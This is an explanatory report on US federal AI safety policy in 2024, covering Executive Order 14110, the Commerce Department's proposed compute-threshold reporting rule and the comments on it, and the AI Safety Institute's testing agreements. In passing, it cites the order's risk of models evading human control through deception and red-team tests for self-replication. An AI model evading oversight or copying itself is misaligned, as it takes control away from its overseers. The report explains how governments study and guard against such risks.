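# US federal AI safety measures of 2024: the reporting rule, the testing agreements and the National Security Memorandum

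## How AI safety policy came to be made by the executive branch

In 2024 the United States had no federal statute on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Federal policy on the most capable systems came from the executive branch, which used existing powers granted by Congress and voluntary agreements with companies. In August the AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, for access to their new models before release. In September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, proposed a rule that would require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. In October President Joe Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25), addressed mainly to the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with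 a security role.

All three measures stem from Executive Order 14110, the "2023 order", which Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. Researchers and funders outside government had been urging such measures, many because they worried that advanced AI could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control. People disagree about how much credit or blame these researchers and funders deserve for what followed.

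### What each kind of executive action can do

The measures took different legal forms, and the form largely settled how well each could survive a change of president.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How a successor undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies, and private parties where a statute or the Constitution allows | By signing another order |
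| Final agency rule | An agency, with power from Congress | Everyone within its terms | By a new rulemaking, or through Congress |
| Proposed agency rule | An agency | Nobody yet | By halting work on it |
| National security memorandum | The president | Federal agencies | By a new presidential directive |
| Memorandum of understanding | The parties to it | Usually nobody, in law | By ceasing to cooperate |

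An executive order has legal force only if it rests on a power that the president holds under Article II of the Constitution or that Congress has delegated, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*. Biden needed a statute to make private companies hand over their test results. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that, among other things, lets the president require companies to supply information about industries that matter to national defence.

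An executive order is attractive because it is fast, since the president need not wait for Congress to legislate or for an agency to write a rule. The next president can reverse it just as quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell their workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton ended the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama ended it again in 2009.

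Agency rules take longer to make and repeal than executive orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, an agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments (typically for at least 30 days), and then publish a final version with its responses. A valid final rule binds people and courts as a statute does. Repealing a rule is also rulemaking, so a new administration has to follow the same steps unless Congress intervenes. Rules that an agency has only proposed don't have this protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024), new presidents from Ronald Reagan to Biden who took over from the other party froze unfinished rules in their first days. BIS had not finished its reporting rule when Biden left office.

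A national security memorandum can have the same legal effect as an executive order. According to the Department of Justice's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order*, the legal effect of a president's action depends on its substance, not its title. Both kinds of directive stay in force after a change of administration until a president acts. The practical difference is secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) notes that presidents classify many national security directives and that the public may wait years or decades to read them.

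A memorandum of understanding, which sets out how two parties intend to work together, is weaker than any of these. The US Geological Survey, another federal agency that signs such memoranda, defines them as legally unenforceable in its *Domestic Memorandum of Understanding*, and Jackson (2024) described the two companies' agreements the same way in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Such an agreement lasts as long as both sides find it useful. That can be a weakness, but it also means that an agreement does not automatically end when a president revokes an order.

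### From company promises to the 2023 order

The Biden administration began with voluntary commitments from companies. On 21 July 2023, Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce them, according to the fact sheet preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the eight commitments. In the first, the companies agreed to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to find flaws or harmful behaviour. This testing would focus on help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical equipment, social harms such as bias, and whether a model could copy itself. The companies also agreed to work towards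 sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, and to guard the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so those clauses applied to no product on the market in July 2023. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the White House presented them as a first step towards binding obligations. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, and Apple signed later. The White House's September announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence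 Companies* (2023), again described the commitments as a bridge to government action.

It is hard to know how firmly the companies felt bound, since many were already doing some of what they promised. After Trump's election in November 2024, a reporter asked sixteen signatories about their commitments for FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection and Scale AI said they would keep their promises, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and several others answered in general terms about working with the new administration.

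The 2023 order turned some of these promises into legal duties. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) fills about 35 pages of the Federal Register, most of them on other matters, such as civil rights, immigration, workers and the government's own use of AI. The parts that led to the reporting rule and the memorandum are short.

They depend on a new legal category, the dual-use foundation model, which section 3(k) defines by several conditions together. Developers must have trained the model on broad data, generally by self-supervision, where a model learns from raw data without human labels. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters (in effect, weights) and must be usable in a wide range of contexts. Last, it must perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health and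 safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. Section 3(k) gives three examples of such risk:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from using its dangerous abilities. This makes sense if theft is one of the concerns, because someone who steals the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

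In section 4.2(a), Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require two kinds of report. The first was from companies that were developing such models or had shown an intent to. They had to keep the government informed of their training plans and the security around them, who owned and held the model weights, how the companies protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The second kind of report was from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, a set of linked machines that can work together on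 one training run. They had to disclose each cluster's location and computing power.

Section 4.2 created duties to inform, but it gave no official the power to stop a training run or block a release. Biden did not adopt the licensing scheme that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others had supported.

In Section 4.8, Biden directed his national security adviser and his deputy chief of staff for policy to oversee the drafting of a national security memorandum and submit it within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. The memorandum was to cover the government's own military and intelligence uses of AI and the threat from adversaries' use. Biden signed it about three months after the deadline.

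### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

The definition in section 3(k) is impractical as a trigger for reporting, because nobody can be sure whether a model will help a novice make a pathogen until someone has tested it, and the government wanted to hear about training runs while companies were still planning them. Section 4.2(b) therefore left the commerce secretary to define technical conditions for the reporting duty. Until then, it set temporary conditions based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

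The general threshold was 10^26 operations. For language models a common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. By that rule a model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens of text:

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. The reporting duty also covered any cluster whose machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Running at that theoretical peak, such a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the 10^26 threshold for other models. At a more realistic third of the peak, it would take about five weeks.

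The order gives no reason for choosing compute, but the general case for it is fairly clear. A developer can calculate the figure in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, all of which it has to budget for. Among models built with similar methods, those trained with more compute tend to perform better across a broad range of tasks. Very large runs cost so much that a high threshold spares universities and small firms. A rule about "high levels of performance" would leave each company to judge its own model, with an incentive to judge it harmless.

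A compute threshold is a weak test of danger because it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. Better training methods and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to reason, which a count of training operations may not capture at all. A very large model, meanwhile, may have no dangerous skill worth reporting. A narrow model may be risky at a modest size, which is presumably why biological models had their own threshold. Biden instructed the commerce secretary to update the conditions regularly, which answers part of the objection as long as the department keeps doing so.

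### The institute, Congress and the revocation

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The announcement (Department of Commerce, 2023) coincided with a summit on AI safety in Britain that Vice President Kamala Harris and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, attended. The institute was to be part of NIST, evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for testing them and work with similar bodies abroad, including Britain's. Raimondo later chose Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

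Section 4.1 of the order required NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming but did not mention an institute. The Commerce Department under Raimondo set one up to do the work. The institute therefore did not depend on the order to exist, but it also had no statute to protect it from a later secretary with other plans. Trump's Commerce Department kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

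Congress could have given any of these measures a firmer legal basis. The White House promised in July 2023 to pursue bipartisan legislation, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, pressed for an AI law, but the Congress of 2023 and 2024 ended without passing one on the safety of advanced models. The executive branch had acted before Congress did, and at the end of 2024 its measures were still the only federal ones in this area.

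From the first promises to the revocation took eighteen months:

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make the voluntary commitments.
- 12 September 2023: Eight more companies join.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the 2023 order.
- 1 November 2023: The Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute.
- 29 August 2024: The institute announces its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST (2024) linked to both the order and the companies' commitments.
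- September 2024: BIS publishes its proposed reporting rule.
- 24 October 2024: Biden signs NSM-25.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the 2023 order.

Trump revoked the 2023 order with one line in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 actions on subjects from climate policy to refugees. He did not cancel NSM-25 at the same time, but told his national security adviser to review every Biden-era national security memorandum and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. Another order that month, in the Federal Register (2025), directed senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order.

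### Quiet advocacy and the evidence for it

Quiet advocacy means trying to shape policy without a public campaign, by advising officials, drafting text for them or supplying them with staff. It is hard to study because an official who takes up an outsider's idea has little reason to say so. Four kinds of evidence can help, though some are much more useful than others.

An early proposal, such as a dated paper that recommended compute thresholds before the government adopted them, shows that an outsider had the idea in time to influence policy, but not that anyone in the White House read it. It is weaker evidence of influence when many people were proposing the same thing.

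Matching text is better evidence when the matching detail is arbitrary. Many people might recommend red-teaming independently, but it would be much harder to explain as coincidence an outside memo from the summer of 2023 that gave the figure of 100 gigabits per second for cluster networks. Even then, both texts may have drawn on the same source. For example, self-replication is in the order's list of test results to report, but it had already appeared in the companies' commitments to the White House three months earlier. An outside paper from September 2023 that included it could have taken it from those commitments.

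Richards describes the usual course of an executive order: an official writes a first draft, the Office of Management and Budget circulates it, and the agencies argue over wording, commonly through at least three drafts and three rounds of comment. Dated drafts would be the best evidence of how a policy was made, because they would show when each clause was added and which office it came from. But the Presidential Records Act closes White House papers to public requests for five years after a president leaves office, and records of how a national security memorandum was drafted may stay classified for longer. Rulemaking is more open because agencies publish the comments they receive, but those comments arrive after the proposal and so reveal little about where it came from.

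The remaining evidence is testimony from the people involved, which is often the most detailed available and also the most self-interested. Advocates want credit, particularly from their funders, officials prefer to present ideas as their own, and opponents of a policy may find it useful to describe it as the work of a lobby. An account is worth more when it goes against the interest of the person giving it, or when people on opposite sides agree on the facts. Even solid proof that an outsider drafted a clause would not show whether officials had already decided to include it and only wanted help with the wording. Claims of this sort are at issue over the role that RAND, a policy research institute, played in the 2023 order.

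## The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule

The 2023 order required the commerce secretary to collect reports from developers of dual-use foundation models and from owners of large computing clusters. It left the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which already surveyed companies in defence-related industries, to decide how often they should report and exactly what to ask. BIS ran a one-off survey in January 2024 and proposed an ongoing reporting requirement in September, but never finalised the rule.

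### The survey of January 2024

BIS sent the mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. BIS briefly described the survey in its notice of the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September.

According to that notice, BIS had collected information through the survey, and "companies that completed the survey" would need to report only additions and changes once the rule took effect. So at least some companies reported to the government under the 2023 order. BIS did not publish their names, their number or what they reported.

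Comments on the proposed rule from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, give some idea of the questions. SIIA (2024) wanted BIS to accept more open-ended answers. It objected to a focus on whether companies would "pause" development or deployment, and thought it more useful to ask whether they had the right safeguards in place. It wanted the questions about outside evaluators to reflect what those evaluators do, since they can rarely decide whether a model is fit for release. It also warned that the benchmarks BIS collected as a measure of general performance were imperfect and could be gamed. If SIIA described the questionnaire fairly, BIS was asking how companies made safety decisions as well as what they were building.

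The proposed rule would have required a company that crossed a threshold to report to BIS without being asked. BIS could instead have kept sending surveys, but the law firm Winston & Strawn (2024) explained that under existing regulations nobody has to respond until BIS issues one, so BIS must first work out whom to ask.

### Who would have had to report

*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), described the duty as one for the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers. The legal text was broader. It would have applied to any "covered U.S. person", meaning any citizen or permanent resident, any individual located in the United States, and any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches. Universities and non-profit groups counted too.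 An American company could not have avoided the duty by training a model in a foreign branch, but a foreign company that trained its models abroad would not have had to report to BIS.

The reporting duty covered training runs of more than 10^26 operations. It also covered acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

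Neither trigger depended on a finding that a model was dangerous. BIS copied the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model into the rule and wrote in the notice that it intended the requirements for such models. But the trigger in the regulation itself was "any AI model training run" above the threshold, which, read literally, would have covered even a very large weather model.

BIS also defined "training" broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. This included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (learning from feedback on the model's outputs), so a company could not have left later stages of training out of its count. In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), CCIA, another technology trade group, complained that the terms "training" and "training run" were still unclear and asked BIS to list activities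 that did not qualify.

BIS changed the 2023 order's cluster trigger by raising the link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. It kept the figure of 10^20 operations per second. The higher speed would probably have excluded some older clusters, since links in AI clusters commonly ran at 200 or 400 gigabits per second. Dropping the single-site condition could have brought in more, because two neighbouring data centres with fast enough links between them might have counted as one cluster. BIS invited comments on the new figures but did not explain them.

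### Quarterly notices and follow-up questions

A company that crossed either threshold, or planned to within six months, would have had to email BIS on a fixed date each quarter.

| Notice due | Covers activities planned up to |
|---|---|
| 15 January | 15 July |
| 15 April | 15 October |
| 15 July | 15 January |
| 15 October | 15 April |

A company that had already planned a run for August would first have reported it on 15 April, because the January notice would have covered only the period to 15 July. Since the six-month windows overlap, BIS would have learned of a run at least three months before it started, provided the company had planned it by the first notice covering its start date.

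The notice would only have to identify the activity. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to a request for clarification, though it could ask for more time to clarify. For the August run, if BIS sent its questions by the end of April, the answers would have been due by the end of May, about two months before training began.

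The questions had to address four subjects. Three came almost word for word from the 2023 order: training plans and their security; the ownership and protection of model weights; and red-team results and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives. The fourth was other information about the models' safety and reliability or about risks to national security. BIS could also ask about other matters. The list did not mention computing clusters, although the order had required their owners to disclose each cluster's location and computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of highly capable AI, asked for a fifth subject covering the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters (MIRI, 2024).

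The proposed rule would not have let BIS approve, delay or forbid a model's training or release. It would have required companies to report the results of relevant red-team tests but not to run any, so a company that had tested very little would have had few results to report. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, said in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that reporting does not guarantee that companies will act responsibly, because they may still rush a model to release without enough testing.

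After sending a notice, a company would have had to report every quarter until it had filed seven statements of no activity in a row. A company that reported a single training run in April 2025, for example, would have filed these short statements from July 2025 to January 2027. It could then have stopped until it crossed a threshold again.

This timetable worked only if companies knew their plans in advance. Suppose a company decided on 20 April to start a large run in May. It would not have had to tell BIS until 15 July, by which time the run might be over. Even then, it was unclear what the company would have had to report, because the notice's preamble referred to activities that had occurred during the quarter, but the regulation's paragraph on what to include mentioned only planned ones. MIRI asked BIS to require a separate report, for example within one business week, when a company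 unexpectedly decided on a run above the threshold. It worried that companies might otherwise start risky runs just after notifying BIS.

### What the thresholds mean in hardware

The size of this gap depends on how quickly a company can complete a training run. A cluster exactly at the threshold would take just under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed. At 40% of that speed, which is closer to what real training runs achieve, it would take about 29 days, less than a third of a quarter.

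Such a cluster would have been very large in 2024. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip at the time, can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers in the BF16 format. (This follows BIS's instructions to count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, and to ignore the higher speeds that a chip can reach by skipping zeros.) The threshold therefore corresponds to about 100,000 chips:

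10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000

With 8-bit numbers, which take less work to process, the H100 is about twice as fast, and roughly 50,000 chips would be enough to reach the threshold. BIS did not specify a number format. An owner of 70,000 H100s would have been over the threshold only by the 8-bit calculation. The choice of format matters more for newer chips. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov put the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's later Rubin chips at 4.4 times their BF16 speed.

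A cluster below the reporting threshold for hardware could still train a model above the 10^26-operation threshold, given time. At 40% utilization, 20,000 H100s would need about five months to perform 10^26 operations in BF16. The proposed rule would have required the developer to report that training run without requiring the cluster's owner to report the hardware.

CCIA and SIIA asked BIS to adopt a consistent way of counting. They pointed to principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members had agreed on a method after BIS sent out its survey. This was probably the industry's easiest request to grant, since BIS gained nothing from letting two companies report the same run differently.

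### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Most of the other objections were harder to resolve. BIS never published a final rule with responses to the comments, so this report takes the agency's position on each objection from its original notice.

The dispute over legal authority began when the 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act. Section 705 of the act lets the president obtain information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS therefore had to show that AI developers mattered to the defence industry, and it devoted much of its notice to this.

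Products such as aircraft, tanks, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI. BIS argued that dual-use foundation models could make these products more effective, and that other countries were working to use such models in their own defence. It concluded that the government needed to know how many American companies were developing these models, in case it had to stimulate development. The government also needed information about safety, because an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military use, and about security, because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model on which the armed forces relied.

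BIS discussed misuse only at the end. It said foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use the models to develop weapons, so the government had to prepare the defence industry for that possibility. For this reason, BIS asked for the same red-team results as the 2023 order, on biological weapons and other dangerous abilities.

The argument fits some of the questions better than others. Counting developers and their machines is close to what BIS had done in earlier surveys, which usually covered topics such as production, supply chains, research and employment. Whether a chatbot can help a novice make a pathogen has much less to do with supplying the armed forces, but the act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, which gave BIS some basis for asking.

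The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns for limited government, asked BIS to withdraw the rule. It called the rule a misuse of emergency powers from the Korean War era and argued that AI was not an emergency that could justify them (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2024). This reading of the statute is not very convincing, because the passage of section 705 that BIS quoted does not require an emergency. The foundation's objection to "ongoing and indefinite" reporting was stronger. BIS was trying to turn a power it had used for individual surveys into permanent supervision of one industry, and it is at least debatable whether Congress had agreed to that.

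Some supporters also wanted a firmer legal basis for the rule. The Center for AI Policy urged Congress to authorise the reporting requirements explicitly, which would have settled the argument about the 1950 act and made the requirements harder for a later president to drop. Congress did not do so. Because there was no final rule to challenge, no court decided whether BIS had read the act correctly.

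### Burden and frequency

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds when it published the proposal, and described them as "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. The lower estimate of zero is surprising because BIS had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. Citing data from the research group Epoch AI, BIS noted that the threshold for models was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models in use. It was setting up the system for models it expected soon.

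The trade groups divided 5,000 hours by 15 companies and got 333 hours each, which they said was far too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, gave the most concrete explanation, saying that a company would need to coordinate its lawyers, the staff who ran its computing infrastructure, built its models and tested them, and the business teams that forecast customers' demand for computing power. BIS's figures imply a minimum of 333 hours per company, not a maximum as the Chamber said, because dividing the same total among fewer companies gives each one more hours. With five companies, each would have 1,000 hours.

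None of the three trade groups gave its own estimate. Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, each of 15 companies would have spent about 3,300 hours a year, roughly the working time of two employees. That is little compared with the cost of the models. In March 2025 Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was below the threshold, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Willison's blog (2025). The Center for AI Policy agreed with BIS that the cost of complying was minimal for companies of this size. SIIA worried about start-ups, but a start-up that could pay for 10^26 operations would hardly be a small business.

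The trade groups mainly asked for less frequent reporting. CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted them annually. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions. Less frequent reporting would have given BIS less advance notice of some training runs. If companies reported every six months and still covered only the next six months, a company might report a planned run only a few days before it began. If it reported only each January, it would not have to report an August run in advance at all. BIS could have made up for this by asking companies to look a full year ahead, but company plans are unreliable over that period. MIRI thought developers would find it difficult to predict even six months ahead, and said that the time between reports should depend on how long large training runs usually took.

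BIS had a better answer on repeated reporting. Companies with nothing new to report could send a simple statement saying so, and those that had completed the January survey would not have to report the same facts again. CCIA and the Chamber still wanted to know whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already declared. Acquiring or developing a cluster triggered the reporting requirement, which suggests that it did not, but elsewhere in the notice BIS wrote that companies would file for as long as they met the requirements. A sentence in the final rule could have clarified this.

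### Keeping the reports secret

The reports would have contained information that competitors and foreign spies would want, including future training plans and how companies guarded their weights. BIS acknowledged this and again relied on section 705. That section bars the government from publishing or disclosing information that companies supplied in confidence, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence.

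The trade groups wanted more than a legal promise of confidentiality. CCIA and the Chamber wanted the reports to be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether they would be. CCIA and SIIA also objected to the use of email. SIIA said that people commonly send an encrypted document in one email and its password in another, which gives both to an intruder who gets into the inbox. It suggested using a secure portal, like the one the government's cybersecurity agency uses for software suppliers, and storing the reports in an isolated system.

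The rule specified email only for the quarterly notices and the statements of no activity, so the objection was a little too broad. BIS would have told companies later how to send their detailed answers. But even a notice that a company plans a very large training run is commercially sensitive. The rule's supporters were also uneasy about email, and the Center for AI Policy recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform. Both sides wanted better security, so BIS had no obvious reason to refuse it.

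They disagreed more about who inside the government should see the reports. SIIA wanted BIS to collect only the minimum it needed for national defence. MIRI proposed three levels of secrecy. Discoveries about how to train models more efficiently would have the strictest protection, comparable to that for weapons designs. Test results for dangerous abilities would be in the middle level, closed to the public but open to bodies such as the AI Safety Institute. Information that posed little risk would have the least protection. Access to the test results would have helped the institute, which was arranging its own access to unreleased models at the time, but the reports could also leak from each additional agency that had them.

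### Requests for a stronger rule

Several safety organisations doubted that BIS would learn enough from what companies chose to tell it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposed the most detailed changes. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, asked BIS to collect the raw data from red-team tests instead of only summaries. Companies usually report average results, and an average can hide a rare case where a model gives real help with a biological attack. Chaudhry also wanted BIS to ask about the testers' expertise and any financial ties to the company, but not their names. Testers who know little biology may find nothing because they do not know what to look for.

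These requests addressed a weakness in the proposal, since the companies were reporting on themselves and BIS had proposed no independent check. They would also have added to the reporting burden and given BIS dangerous details to protect. Chaudhry suggested that companies unable to share the raw data could give a range of results instead, which might have provided most of the benefit at less risk.

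BIS could also check a company's account by hearing from its staff. Chaudhry proposed a confidential channel through which employees could warn BIS about national-security risks or tell it that a report had misrepresented their findings. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended a voluntary channel for both company staff and third parties. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, sent suggestions on red-teaming and security.

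The most ambitious proposals concerned hardware. Chaudhry wanted a national register of large collections of advanced chips, with reports from chip makers and data centres that BIS could compare with those from AI developers. Later, security features on the chips might confirm their location and how their owners were using them. MIRI wanted cluster owners to describe how they would shut their machines down in an emergency, citing a fire at a French data centre where it took three hours to cut off the electricity. Such requests went beyond finding out what companies were building and would have prepared the government to intervene, which BIS had not proposed to do.

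### Whether compute was the right trigger

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, supported collecting data about the AI industry but rejected the way BIS chose who would have to report. It called compute a poor measure of risk and asked for performance thresholds that would change as AI improved (Center for Data Innovation, 2024). Such thresholds would match draft guidelines in which the AI Safety Institute told developers to assess risk by looking at a model's abilities.

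However, the two agencies had different jobs, since BIS wanted to learn about models before anyone could test them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends this more limited use of compute as a first filter to select models for notification and further examination. On that view, requiring some paperwork for a harmless model above the threshold is a tolerable mistake, but a dangerous model below it is a more serious problem because BIS may never hear about it.

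The think tank also worried about open-source projects, in which many people may contribute to a model that no one clearly owns. This was mostly hypothetical at 10^26 operations, since informal groups of volunteers could not have paid for the computing power. A large company that released its weights to the public would have faced a different problem, because asking who possesses the weights and how the developer keeps them safe makes little sense once anyone can download them.

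MIRI accepted much of the criticism of using compute as a measure but called compute the best measure available. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so it wanted BIS to lower the thresholds over time. The Center for AI Policy also supported compute as an interim measure that BIS should keep revising.

BIS promised to update the thresholds, and its notice suggested that updates might limit how many more companies came under the rule as AI developed, which implies raising the thresholds. Epoch AI forecast the number of models above various compute thresholds and concluded that regulators would have to either raise the thresholds or deal with a large number of models. As the technology improves, it becomes harder for a single threshold to limit reporting to a few leading companies while also covering smaller training runs that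 have become more capable.

By 2025 it was also becoming less clear what the number measured. Epoch AI pointed out in a separate analysis that developers increasingly relied on methods such as generating artificial training data and training one model on the outputs of another. These methods can use a lot of compute and greatly improve a model, but regulators often do not count them. BIS's broad definition of training would have covered some of this work, such as reinforcement learning, but it was less clear whether the compute one model used to produce training data for another would count.

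Anthropic's figures from December 2026 provide a test of the threshold, a little over two years after BIS proposed it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gave data on the progress of the company's models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that this included the stages after the initial training. The figures are therefore comparable with BIS's definition.

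Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that some models below the threshold had advanced the state of the art. In his view, a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He said reliance on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, but since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most companies because he believed it trained its models more efficiently.

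MIRI's estimate from October 2024 would have led to nearly the same number. About 27 months passed between BIS's proposal and Anthropic's disclosure. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about ten in that time:

2^(27/8) ≈ 10

A model that took 10^26 operations to train in September 2024 would take only about 10^25 by December 2026, so BIS would have had to lower its threshold tenfold to keep covering models of the same ability.

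The original threshold might still have covered the strongest models. Nesov, guessing from outside the company, thought Anthropic's statement was consistent with more than 10^26 operations for Claude Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. If Anthropic had reported one model above 10^26, BIS could also have asked about its smaller dual-use foundation models, because the follow-up questions covered these models in general and their definition had no compute threshold. The main risk was that a capable developer would never cross either threshold, perhaps because it trained efficiently on rented machines. BIS might then have heard from the cloud company that owned a large enough cluster, but not from the developer using it.

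Performance thresholds have become somewhat more practical since 2024, at least for companies willing to share their data. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers can use this loss to forecast how strong a model will be. But it doesn't reflect what the model learns later through reinforcement learning, so by itself it would miss some of the same improvements that have made compute a less reliable measure.

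### What became of the rule

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. BIS did not publish a final version before Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction BIS had been carrying out and one of the legal authorities it had cited for the rule.

There is no sign that BIS later finalized the rule. In February 2026, the database FR Tracker still listed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) as a proposed rule, with no matching final rule. BIS appears to have abandoned the proposal without formally withdrawing it, although the listing is better evidence that there was no final rule than that there was no withdrawal. In either case, companies had no duty to report under the proposal.

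BIS based the survey on the Defense Production Act and Executive Order 13603, a 2012 order that delegated the president's powers under the act to the Commerce Department. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order did not cancel either. BIS had sent the survey in January 2024, before it proposed any new rule, and a later administration could use the same powers to question AI companies again.

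## The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

The proposed reporting rule would have required companies to tell the government what their own tests had found. The agreements of August 2024 let the AI Safety Institute itself test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but only because the two companies had consented. Unlike the rule, the agreements outlasted the Biden administration, and by May 2026 the institute had agreements with five developers.

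### What NIST announced

NIST, the institute's parent agency, announced the agreements on 29 August 2024. Some later accounts wrongly date them to 2025, possibly because NIST's web page for the announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, also shows that it was updated on 4 February 2025.

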